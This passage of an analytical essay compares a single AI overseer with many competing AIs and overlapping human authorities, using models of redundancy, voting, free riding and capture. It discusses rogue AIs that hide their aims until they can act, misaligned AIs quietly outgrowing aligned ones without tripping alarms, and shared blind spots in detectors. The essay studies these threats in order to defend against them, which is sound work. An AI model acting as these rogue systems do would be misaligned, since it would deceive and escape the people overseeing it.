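The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a different reason for preferring many AIs. People have to get a single overseer's values right the first time, but with many AIs they can learn from the faults of early systems and build better ones. He thinks that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. This argument is good for ordinary faults but weaker for an AI that hides its aims until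 it can act on them, because people can learn only from failures that they notice and survive.

Millidge also argues that other AIs could contain a rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals, if enough of them are aligned and defence is not much weaker than attack. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed for an attack with those needed to prevent or defeat it. The balance is even if one defender can hold off one equally strong attacker, and attackers have a large advantage if it takes ten defenders.

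A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a single overseer would have a 10% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose eleven equally strong AIs take its place, each with an independent 10% chance of misalignment, and all the aligned AIs unite against all the misaligned ones.

| Defenders needed to hold one attacker | Most rogues the group can contain | Chance that the rogues win |
|---|---|---|
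| 1 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% |

If one defender can hold off one attacker, eleven AIs are far safer than one. If it takes ten defenders to hold off each attacker, eleven AIs are three times as dangerous as one. Defenders that leave the fighting to others increase the risk in the same way as a stronger attack.

The calculation also assumes that most AIs are aligned. If only one in ten were, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, eleven evenly matched AIs would have an aligned majority only 0.03% of the time, while a single AI would have a 10% chance of being aligned. Eleven copies of one model would be little safer than a single AI, since they would share the same flaws. Millidge thinks AIs might exchange parts of their minds as bacteria exchange genes, which could make even separately built systems more alike.

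A rogue AI that could beat any single rival might not be able to beat several together. Millidge draws on strategy games such as Civilization, in which a large empire grows ever faster until the other human players combine against it. He admits that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history, when communication was slow and rulers wanted things besides relative power. AIs could communicate quickly, but they might also want other things.

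### When is it too late?

Defeating an attacker eventually isn't always enough, because the balance between attackers and defenders may change once an attack has begun, and some of the damage may be permanent. A system that reacts late can therefore be adequate for one harm and useless for another.

Responding late to an engineered pandemic usually fails, because the attacker needs only one release while the defenders have to protect everybody. If infections double every three days, a month's delay multiplies them about a thousandfold. AGI could help the defenders, who could work openly, while the attacker would probably have to work in secret. The Foresight Institute notes that scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days, but testing it and producing enough doses took much longer. Unless strong defences are already in place, the watchers have to find the laboratory before the release.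 That means monitoring small equipment with many legitimate uses, which is much more intrusive than monitoring uranium, because hardly anyone has a private reason to own uranium.

A rogue AI may leave more time to respond. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's AI capability and doubles in strength each month relative to all other AIs combined. It would match them in just under seven months. If attack and defence were evenly balanced, a coalition that acted in the second month would still vastly outmatch it, but one that waited a year would lose. Millidge thinks computer security generally favours the defender, though he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at breaking in.

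Plural enforcement looks most promising against illegal seizures of power, because pressure from other states may later undo some of the damage. A few officials might stop the plotters early on by refusing to hand over their access codes, but once the plotters control an automated army, stopping them might take an invasion, and other states are unlikely to invade a country with nuclear weapons.

Cruelty to digital minds hardly fits the comparison, because the victims have no defence. Their owner can control everything they perceive and remember. Stopping it late would still end the suffering, but in a single day, a million copies running at a hundred times human speed would together live through about 270,000 years of experience.

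### Competition among the police

Containing a rogue AI also requires the other AIs to stay aligned. Millidge himself warns that competition could erode the values of all the AIs. An AI that spends some of its resources helping people grows more slowly than one that spends everything on growth. Suppose that an AI reinvesting all its resources doubles in size every month, while the aligned AIs reinvest 95% and grow at a rate 5% lower. The AI that reinvests everything would double relative to the others every 20 months. If it began with 1% of total capability, it would match all the others combined in about eleven years without attacking anyone or setting off a tripwire.

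Values could also change without such selection. AIs would keep learning from each other, and Millidge worries that almost any random drift would move their values further from human values. Exact copying could slow the drift, but it would also preserve mistakes and lose some of the benefit of repeated attempts.

Common rules could remove some of the pressure. If the selfish AI had to pay the same 5% as the others, its advantage would disappear. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes measures such as charges for harm to others, safety certificates that let an agent charge more, and limits on how much power any group of agents can accumulate. The rules would have to apply almost everywhere, or the fastest growth would move to places without them. A plural order may therefore need some authority over all the competitors to keep competition from ruining it.

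A single overseer would escape this pressure because it would have no competitors, though its values could still drift as it learned.

### Cruelty inside a closed facility

Suppose a company runs conscious programs in its own data centre and torments them, for research or amusement. Rival powers lose nothing by ignoring this, and some of them may be the company's customers. By contrast, they have a strong reason to stop a neighbour from making a bioweapon, because they might be its victims.

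The signs that plural enforcers rely on are mostly missing too. The Foresight Institute's shield uses physical evidence, which may not distinguish a torture program from a weather forecast, since both turn electricity into heat. A ledger of dealings between agents would not record a prisoner that never deals with anyone. States with off-switches could intervene, but cutting the power might destroy the victims. Brin's informers come closest to a solution, because they can earn a reward even when the crime does them no harm. But the owner chooses which AIs work in the building and whether they can contact anyone outside it.

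To find the cruelty, outsiders would need inspection rights that few companies or states would grant willingly. They would need a register of every site with enough computing power to run a mind, and nobody knows how much that is. Inspectors would need to enter at short notice without the owner's consent. They would have to count the chips and check the electricity use against the declared work, or the owner could show them a few machines doing harmless work and hide the rest. They would also have to read the programs and their memory, and confirm that these were the programs running. If they found cruelty, they would need the power to pause a program and preserve it. A digital mind would also need some way to complain without its owner punishing it.

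Such access would expose trade secrets, private data and military plans. Bostrom and Shulman's self-erasing digital inspector might make it tolerable, if rival powers trusted its code. But the inspector would have to recognize digital suffering, and nobody has a confirmed case for it to learn from. Without an accepted test, inspectors could not tell a false alarm from a real case, and an owner could always insist that a system's apparent cries of pain were only text.

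Someone would also have to care enough to pay for all this. People campaign against cruelty that doesn't affect them, so public concern might be enough in some countries, but the company could move to another. Governments could supply advanced chips only to owners who accept inspectors, and could let several bodies inspect the same site so that an owner couldn't avoid enforcement by winning over one of them. A single overseer could enter without these bargains, but nobody could inspect the overseer's own computers.

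## Models of detection: extra watchers, shared blind spots and false alarms

Letting several bodies inspect the same site helps only if they don't all overlook the same thing. Suppose three authorities watch for anyone making a pandemic pathogen, and each misses 10% of attempts. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

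Now suppose that a fifth of each authority's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps a laboratory method that all three consider harmless. All three then miss the same 2% of attempts. Each authority misses about 8.2% of the other 98%, and all three together miss about 0.05% of those. The combined miss rate is about 2.05%, which is twenty times the earlier figure and no better than that of a single overseer that misses 2%. A hundred authorities with the same blind spot would still miss 2%.

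The blind spot cuts the chance of stopping every one of 100 independent attempts from about 90% to 13%. The 13% figure assumes that attackers hit the blind spot only by chance, but attackers who know about it can use it every time.

### The case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in a 1969 article, when reformers wanted to abolish any agency that repeated another's work. He describes a pilot who landed an airliner safely with an impaired rudder by using other features of the aircraft, and credits the redundancy built into all planes. Landau took his theory of redundancy from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's explanation that adding backups one by one cuts the chance of failure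 exponentially, so great reliability may be quite cheap.

Landau also thought that duplication reveals mistakes. Another Acquisition Talk post, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), reports his argument that "error could not be detected" if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts. The blog's own example is rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and SpaceX's competing rocket was the only reason it learned that one could cost under $100 million.

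Overlapping authorities can compare records to estimate how much each one misses, which may be a bigger advantage for policing than the extra coverage. If one authority catches 100 plots and a second missed ten of them, the second can estimate that it misses about 10% of plots. A lone overseer has nothing to compare itself with. But the comparison cannot reveal a shared blind spot, because nobody has a record of the plots that everyone missed. In the example above, the three authorities would conclude from their records that each misses 8.2% and that all three together miss 0.05%, when the true combined figure is nearly forty times higher.

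### Where shared blind spots come from

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes several accidents that taught engineers about shared blind spots. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too big for the system to handle, shut down, and passed control to an identical backup. The backup failed in the same way a few milliseconds later.

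A backup of a different design might have saved the rocket. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish identical backups from ones that do the same job in different ways, such as the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry American nuclear warheads. In the pathogen case, one authority could track DNA orders, another could inspect buildings and a third could pay informers. If all three run AI models, they may be less different than they look, because the models may make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often two models do so.

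Downer also points out that a backup that rarely does anything can break without anyone noticing, a fault that American regulators criticised in the Boeing 737's rudder controls in 1995. A world body that steps in only when a nation fails might likewise have lost its trained staff or its access by the time anyone needs it. Downer adds that redundant systems need a component to decide which part has failed and which should take over, and that this component is often a single point of failure. In a polycentric order, it might be the shared register of suspects or the court that settles which authority has jurisdiction.

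### When extra guards make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure in three ways.

Adding watchers can also introduce common-mode errors, in which a single fault brings down the whole system. An extra engine protects an aircraft if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard could be a traitor. Suppose each of our pathogen watchers has a 1% chance of secretly working for the plotters, and that one traitor can warn them about everybody's investigations. A single watcher then fails 10.9% of the time, a group of two fails 3.0% of the time, and a group of three 3.1%. A group of twelve fails 11.4% of the time, which is worse than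 one watcher alone.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn (2004) replied that a large force can also withstand a traitor better. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. A larger force can also make sure that nobody is ever alone with anything critical. So the danger depends mostly on how much one traitor can do alone. Authorities could share their alarms while keeping their sources and raid plans to themselves. They would lose some efficiency, but a traitor in one authority could not warn the plotters about everything.

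Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, where each guard does less because others are there. He illustrated it with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on how effectiveness is assumed to fall. If each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If the multiplier is 0.95, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% as guards are added. Extra guards could also make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away.

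The third mechanism is overcompensation. People who feel safer take more risks, so the managers of a well-guarded site might start more dangerous projects. Governments that trusted a global system for detecting pathogens might permit riskier research.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation where managers keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. The simulation supported two of them. With common-mode error, security improved at first and then fell, because the managers hired guards faster than they could vet them, which made it easier for terrorists to infiltrate the force. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration worse, but did not reduce security by itself. Overcompensation did not reduce it either, although it led managers to take on new risks until the site was vulnerable to infiltrators. When the managers expanded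 vetting along with the force, security recovered.

The finding about shirking follows largely from an assumption about how far a guard's effectiveness can fall. In the conference version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan never let it fall below 55%, so a big enough force could always make up for shirking. In Sagan's model, effectiveness falls to zero. Neither figure comes from observing guards. Bunn therefore proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already have to undergo, though he noted that guards who know a test is coming are less likely to shirk.

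Shirking may be a bigger problem among agencies than among guards, because agencies have no common commander who can order them to work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work on duplicated agencies for treating each agency's behaviour as fixed. That assumption leaves out both competition and the temptation to let others do the work, which game theorists study as the volunteer's dilemma.

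### False alarms and voting

So far, an alarm from any one watcher has been enough. Now suppose that each of the three authorities also raises a false alarm on 1% of the innocent laboratories it examines, and that these errors are independent. The table shows the results under different rules for when the police may raid.

| Alarms needed for a raid | Misses, if independent | Misses, with the shared blind spot | False alarms |
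|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 2.05% | 3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 24% | 0.0001% |

Of a million innocent laboratories, the police would raid about 30,000 under the first rule, 300 under the second and one under the third. But requiring two alarms instead of one makes misses 28 times as common, even when the watchers are independent, and cuts the chance of stopping every one of 100 attempts from 90% to 6%.

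False alarms can also have shared causes. For example, a legitimate vaccine laboratory may look suspicious to every authority. If a fifth of each authority's false alarms come from cases like this, the two-alarm rule produces about 2,200 wrongful raids per million laboratories instead of 300.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz found the general pattern behind these figures. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, final version 1986) compares two ways for fallible people to approve projects. In a "polyarchy", either of two people can approve a project, while in a "hierarchy" both must. The polyarchy always accepts more of the good projects than the hierarchy does, but also more of the bad ones. Which is better depends on how many projects are good and how bad each kind of mistake is.

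Their result applies to policing if the project is a raid. Let *a* be the share of suspects who are guilty, *G* the good done by raiding a guilty one, and *H* the harm done by raiding an innocent one. Let *p* be the chance that a watcher accuses a guilty suspect, and *q* the chance that it accuses an innocent one. Letting either of two watchers order a raid is better than requiring both if

*a* *G* *p*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*) *H* *q*(1 − *q*).

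The two rules give different results only when the watchers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether raids in those cases do more good than harm. If one laboratory in a million is making a pandemic pathogen, and *p* is 90% and *q* is 1%, the raids are justified only if stopping the pandemic is worth more than about 110,000 wrongful raids. If the pandemic would kill a million people, the raids would save roughly nine lives for each extra wrongful raid. Many people would accept this, but the same rule would be absurd for a crime with a single victim. For a raid on a nuclear-armed state, *H* would also have to include the risk of war.

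Dividing power among several authorities can make oversight strict or lax, depending on what each authority has the right to do. Someone planning a dangerous experiment needs only one careless country if any country can license it, but needs every country to be careless if any can forbid it. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, apart from the coordination each requires, a polyarchy whose members can each veto a project accepts the same projects as a hierarchy whose members must all approve.

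These comparisons hold everyone's standards fixed, but people adjust their standards to the system they work in. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer can be more lenient because somebody else will check. Members of a polyarchy set stricter standards, because nobody will check their approvals and because the other member has already rejected some of the projects they see. In an example where good and bad projects had equal stakes, this adjustment made the polyarchy superior whenever fewer than half the projects were good, whereas with fixed standards a shortage of good projects had favored the hierarchy. Justified raids are also rare, since most suspects are innocent, so this result is mildly encouraging for overlapping authorities, provided that each of them bears the consequences of its own mistakes.

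A vote allows rules between these extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) work out how many committee members should have to agree. If raiding every suspect would do more good than raiding none, and the watchers are more likely to miss a guilty suspect than to accuse an innocent one, the committee should require no more than a simple majority. If both conditions are reversed, it should require at least a simple majority.

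Adding watchers can reduce both misses and false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that combining hierarchies and polyarchies in enough layers brings both error rates as close to zero as one likes, but at a rapidly rising cost. If six of our watchers worked in three pairs, with a raid whenever both members of any pair agreed, they would miss 0.7% of attempts and raise false alarms about 0.03% of innocent laboratories. Requiring any three of the six to agree instead would lower these rates to 0.13% and 0.002%, but all six would have to report to the same place. These results assume independent errors. With the shared blind spot, no arrangement could bring misses below 2%.

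### The danger of acting alone

Letting any one authority act alone becomes more dangerous as the number of authorities grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action without the others' consent. Each member estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one member's error is large enough to make the estimate positive.

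In their model, an action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty. For example, a few states could wrongly suspect a data centre of housing a rogue AI, and one of them could bomb it without any of them being malicious or especially careless.

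Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members counter the curse by sharing their evidence, demanding a higher estimated value before acting, or deferring to a majority vote. In the model with five members, the chance of a mistaken action is 58% if anyone may act and 3% if three must agree. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because five members with vetoes would have a 58% chance of blocking an action whose true value was +1. The United Nations Security Council gives such a veto to each of its five permanent members.

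Independent errors help authorities catch plots, but they also make mistaken action more likely. If all twenty members relied on the same evidence and made the same error, the chance of a mistaken action would stay at 16%. Sharing intelligence can protect innocent suspects from the authority most prone to false alarms, but it can also spread one agency's mistaken belief that a site is harmless.

The history of lone action is more mixed than the model suggests. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War though most of his colleagues would presumably have objected. They concede that following their advice throughout history might not have made things better overall. The town of Reedley also acted alone when it went ahead with its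 own inspection after the FBI had closed its inquiry.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will look for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and very rare disasters, where no such safeguards have developed. Policing after AGI would involve all three.

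One compromise is to let any authority order an inspection but require several to agree before anyone uses force. An inspection gives the other authorities evidence to judge, and if it was a mistake, the laboratory loses a day's work. This works well when a laboratory would need weeks to produce a pathogen. It works less well against a rogue AI that could copy itself elsewhere during the vote, so any single authority might also need the power to impose a short freeze.

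### Checks inside a single overseer

This arithmetic does not require the watchers to belong to different governments. A single overseer could run many detectors and let any of them raise an alarm. It could also require that they use different methods, whereas separate governments might all buy the same cheap product. It could compare the detectors' records to estimate how much each one misses. For random errors, such as a broken sensor or a misread label, internal checks could be as independent as external ones.

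The overseer's own errors are harder to avoid. It decides what counts as a threat, which data its detectors learn from and when they are good enough to use. It could hire separate teams to build the detectors, but a mistake in its instructions would affect every team.

Shared values cause a different problem, because the checks may all notice an act and agree that it is acceptable. An overseer convinced that digital minds cannot suffer would get no reports of cruelty to them from three hundred detectors that shared its view. Armstrong describes something similar among researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities.

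The owner also chooses the checkers. In a model by Sah and Stiglitz, a single person who makes all the appointments is more likely to choose a staff that is entirely competent or entirely incompetent. Another of their papers, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), finds that the quality of managers varies more over time in centralised systems.

The risk of abuse depends partly on how many people appoint the checkers. Suppose one in ten appointers is corrupt and chooses only corrupt checkers, while the rest choose only honest ones. If one person appoints three checkers, there is a 10% chance that all three are corrupt. If three people appoint one each, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one checker is corrupt rises from 10% to 27%. Separate appointments are therefore safer when one honest checker can raise the alarm, but more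 dangerous when one corrupt checker can do the damage alone.

Internal checks are weakest against crimes by the overseer itself, since it can dismiss a checker, rewrite it or ignore its report. The overseer could promise not to do so, and Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy can match a polyarchy only if it makes "hard and fast commitments not to intervene" in its members' decisions. But a promise that the overseer can cancel gives the checkers little protection. If an outside body can enforce the promise, the overseer no longer has the final say.

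## Models of incentives: free riding, safe havens and capture

These calculations mostly assume that watchers do their jobs as well as they can. Real authorities also care how much money and effort the work takes, and someone may offer to pay them to neglect it. Sagan's guards shirked because others were on duty. Governments can shirk for the same reason, and offenders can seek out those that do.

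Economists call safety from a pandemic a public good because everybody enjoys it, including those who did nothing to provide it. Each authority is therefore tempted to free ride, that is, to enjoy the protection while leaving the watching or enforcing to others.

### How efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with city walls. If everyone works on a single wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, attackers will climb it at the lowest point, so safety depends on the weakest effort, or "weakest link". If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

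| What safety depends on | Policing tasks of this kind | What self-interested authorities do |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Containing a rogue AI with the combined strength of other AIs; searching a mass of records; resisting a coup | The one with the most to gain for its costs does the work, and the rest free ride |
| Best single effort | Designing a vaccine; recognising a new kind of weapon; raiding a site that several bodies can reach | The same |
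| Weakest link | Stopping the release of a pathogen anywhere; keeping a dangerous recipe secret | Nobody does more than the least willing |

Closing one facility that is cruel to digital minds spares its victims whatever happens elsewhere, so total enforcement effort matters. But if the owners can move their programs abroad, the country with the laxest enforcement (the weakest link) matters more.

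In Varian's model, an authority values safety at *v*, pays *c* for each unit of effort, and keeps adding effort until another unit isn't worth the price. If the chance of failure falls exponentially with effort, as e^(−*x*) for *x* units, the authority stops when that chance equals *c*/*v*. Take two states that value safety equally but have different costs, so that one would stop at a 1% risk and the other at 20%. For a task where the best effort or the total counts, the first state does everything and the risk is 1%. For a weakest-link task, the risk is 20%, because the first state gains nothing by being more careful than the second. (It could be worse, since if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start.)

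The two states together would do best with a risk of 10.5%, so the first should be willing to pay the second to improve. A single overseer that cared about both would choose that level without any bargaining.

Adding authorities therefore has opposite effects on different tasks. If their costs vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include one that can design a vaccine cheaply, but also one that finds policing very expensive. Varian concludes that more participants make a system more reliable in the total-effort case and less reliable in the weakest-link case. If all authorities have the same costs and benefits, their number does not change the risk they accept. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in the laboratory that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, as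 the theory predicts.

AGI could help the weakest link by making monitoring cheaper. If *c* fell tenfold, the careless state would accept a 2% risk instead of 20%. But cheap monitoring doesn't help where a government sees no benefit in it, for example because it thinks digital minds cannot suffer.

Fines can also help, depending on how they are designed. For weakest-link tasks, Varian finds that making a party pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort. A negligence rule does better, where a court sets a standard of care and anyone who fell short of it pays for the damage. The minimum rules of a nested order could serve as that standard, if the larger authority checks compliance in advance, because after a pandemic there may be nobody able to pay.

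### Safe havens

Offenders can move to a jurisdiction with weak enforcement, which makes it a safe haven. Suppose that 99 jurisdictions each miss 1% of attempts to make a pandemic pathogen and one misses 50%. If attempts are spread evenly, about 1.5% succeed, so the system looks fairly effective. But an offender who can move to the weak jurisdiction has a 50% chance of success.

Even if only one offender in ten can move, the overall rate rises to 6.3%. Making the 99 good police forces ten times better would leave a mobile offender's chances at 50%, while bringing the bad force up to their standard would cut those chances to 1%. So in a plural order, the quality of the worst member should be a much greater concern than the average quality.

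Real cases are usually less extreme, because moving takes money and contacts, and shipping a laboratory abroad may attract attention. An offender also has to know which jurisdiction is weak, though an AGI adviser would probably make that easier to find out. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies such intermediate cases, which economists call "weaker-link" goods.

A second layer of enforcement is the natural remedy. If a world body watches the same territory and independently misses 10% of attempts, the mobile offender's chance of success falls from 50% to 5%, but there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of ten such attempts succeeds. Independence is also hard to arrange where the state is weak. If the world body depends on that state's police for its information, it will tend to miss the same plots, and the offender's chance of success could stay close to 50%.

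Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, simulated what happens when a harm spreads further than the power to punish it. Players on a grid can contribute to a common fund or cheat, and they tend to copy players anywhere on the grid who do better. Punishers can reach only the cheats within a certain distance. Near certain sharp thresholds, a small reduction in the share of potential cheats within reach can make cooperation collapse.

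If cheating gains a company 1 and the fine is 2, cheating is profitable whenever the chance of being within the enforcer's reach is below half. Raising that chance from 49% to 51% therefore takes the fine from deterring nobody to deterring everyone. The model also distinguishes punishers who pay only when they punish somebody from those who fund a permanent institution. The permanent institution needs greater reach to survive, because its members pay even when there is nobody to fine.

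This result is worrying for rules against cruelty to digital minds or reckless AI development, where many offenders would be profit-seeking businesses. It applies less to bioterrorists. Fines don't deter people who want to cause a catastrophe, so extra coverage is useful only because it catches more of them.

### Leaving it to somebody else

When several bodies in one jurisdiction can act, each may wait for another, as the agencies in the Reedley case could. Diekmann (1985) modelled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In the simple version that Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke describe, *n* players learn of a task that needs only one volunteer. Each volunteer loses *c*. If at least one player volunteers, everybody gets a benefit of 1; otherwise, everybody gets nothing.

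Let the players be watchers who have all noticed the same suspicious laboratory, and let *q* be the chance that any one of them stays at home. Inspecting gives a watcher 1 − *c* for certain. Staying at home gives it 1 unless all the others stay at home too, so on average it gets 1 − *q*^(*n*−1). If the watchers are alike and cannot talk, each must find the two choices equally good, because otherwise all of them would inspect or none would. So *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*, and the chance that nobody inspects is

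*q*^*n* = *c*^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The results for a cost of one tenth of the benefit are as follows.

| Watchers | Chance that each one inspects | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A lone watcher always inspects, since a payoff of 0.9 is better than nothing. With more watchers, each one inspects less often, which more than cancels out the extra help. Each still gets only 0.9 on average, so adding watchers makes none of them better off.

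Free riding is most dangerous when the signs of guilt are weak, as the early signs of rare crimes usually are. If the watchers knew that the laboratory was guilty, the cost of an inspection would be trivial compared with the benefit of stopping a pandemic. If *c* were a thousandth of the benefit, ten watchers would all fail to act less than 0.05% of the time. But suppose the evidence suggests only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guilt, and that stopping a real pandemic is worth 10,000 times the cost of an inspection to each watcher. The expected benefit is then only ten times the cost, which gives the same figures as the table.

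Reimbursing authorities for inspections reduces free riding. If any authority that inspects gets back nine tenths of the cost, the chance that none of the ten inspects falls from 7.7% to 0.6%. Paying the full cost or more makes every authority willing to inspect, but all ten may then inspect the same laboratory.

Assigning the duty to a particular watcher is cheaper. If everyone knows that only the county inspects warehouses, the county has a good reason to go, because otherwise it gets nothing. A penalty slightly larger than the cost of inspecting would make it go even if it suspected that others might. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate freely, and they could use that communication to agree on whose turn it is.

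The drawback is that everything now depends on the county. A nested order can deal with this by giving the county a deadline, after which the duty passes to the state and then to the nation. The deadline matters because a county that expects the state to step in might do nothing. Varian finds the same temptation when contributors to a total-effort task act one after another. The first can leave the work to the second, and the result is sometimes less reliable, and never more reliable, than when they act at the same time.

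Not all joint work fits this game. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, and if it starts low enough, larger groups can be more likely to act. Sanctions against a state that shelters offenders may work this way, since each country risks less retaliation when many join in. *Let George Do It* also points out that large groups that have overcome free riding are easy to find. So the model is best read as a warning against giving authorities overlapping powers without an agreed order in which they must act.

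### Paying for the police

The institution that punishes free riders also needs funding, and its members can free ride by leaving others to provide it. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) uses a model of climate agreements to compare one global institution with many local ones.

In the main simulations, 100 players meet in groups of four. Each can contribute a tenth of its wealth towards preventing a disaster. If fewer than three in a group contribute, everyone in that group risks losing their remaining wealth. Some players also pay a tax to support an institution that fines those who don't contribute. A local institution can operate when at least one group member pays the tax, while a global one needs 25 taxpayers in the whole population. Players tend to copy those who are doing better, and occasionally try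 something else at random.

When the risk of disaster was 20%, groups met their target 56.6% of the time with local institutions and 0.05% of the time with a global one. Once enough players supported the global institution, the free riders disappeared, and paying the tax began to look pointless. Support then fell below 25, the institution collapsed, and free riding returned for a long time. Local institutions could survive in some groups while failing in others. When the risk was 50%, most players contributed anyway, and groups met their target 97.6% of the time with local institutions and 95.3% with a global one.

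The collapse is plausible for rare severe abuses, because a successful global inspectorate would have few visible results to justify its budget. Still, the model is weak evidence against a single overseer, because the global institution in it depends on voluntary payments, whereas a powerful AI overseer could collect taxes or fund itself.

The other difference is that each group in the model faces its own disaster, so a group of four that succeeds is safe even if its neighbours fail. A pandemic that starts in one group would reach them all. If 25 separate groups each had a 97.6% chance of success, the chance that all 25 succeeded would be about 54%. At 56.6% each, it would be less than one in a million. Local institutions can be much better at getting cooperation started and still be far too unreliable for a weakest-link task, which fails if any one group fails.

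Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of institution is robust to free riding. In a newer model of the same family, presented in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, the members of each group vote on whether their institution should reward contributors or punish free riders. Voting produces more cooperation than the earlier designs, again mainly when the risk is low.

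### Buying a watcher's silence

An authority may also do its job badly because somebody bribes its officials, which is one form of capture. The usual defence is to pay officials for reporting offences, but the reward has to be at least as attractive as the bribe.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing the work among several regulators can make capture cheaper to prevent, even if all of them are selfish. In its model, each regulator sees only part of the evidence, so it doesn't know exactly how much its silence is worth.

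In a simplified example, an illegal laboratory would pay 100 to avoid closure. One piece of evidence is enough to close it, and a second would add a fine of 20. A single regulator holding both pieces can ask for up to 120 to keep quiet, so the reward for reporting honestly must be at least 120. If two regulators hold one piece each, the laboratory values each one's silence at 100 if the other has found nothing, but at only 20 if the other is about to report. A regulator that wants to be sure of a deal can therefore ask for only 20. Rewards of 20 each, or 40 in total, are then enough to keep both honest.

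This assumes that the regulators hold different evidence, keep it from each other, and make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to gamble could ask for 100, collect it if the other had found nothing, and otherwise report honestly. Stopping that would take a reward of 100 for each regulator, which is more than the single regulator cost.

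The regulators must not collude with each other either. If they pooled their evidence and bargained together, they could again demand 120, and separating them would have achieved nothing. In *The Effect of Supervisor Collusion on the Spread of Corruption*, Lameke, Malukisa Nkuku and colleagues find that collusion by supervisors can explain a 54-fold rise in the wage that would deter Kinshasa's traffic police from cheating.

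This conflicts with the advice to share intelligence. Authorities that share it make fewer isolated mistakes, but they also learn how valuable their silence would be. They could perhaps exchange evidence only after each has filed a report it cannot withdraw.

Separate regulators can also work at different times. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a firm that might cause an accident. One monitor inspects the firm beforehand, and another may investigate afterwards and discover any bribe. The firm can then pay off the first monitor only when the second finds nothing, so each bribe has to be larger. If large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, this makes capture more difficult. Canada made a change of this kind when it moved the investigation of air accidents from the department that set the safety rules to an independent board.

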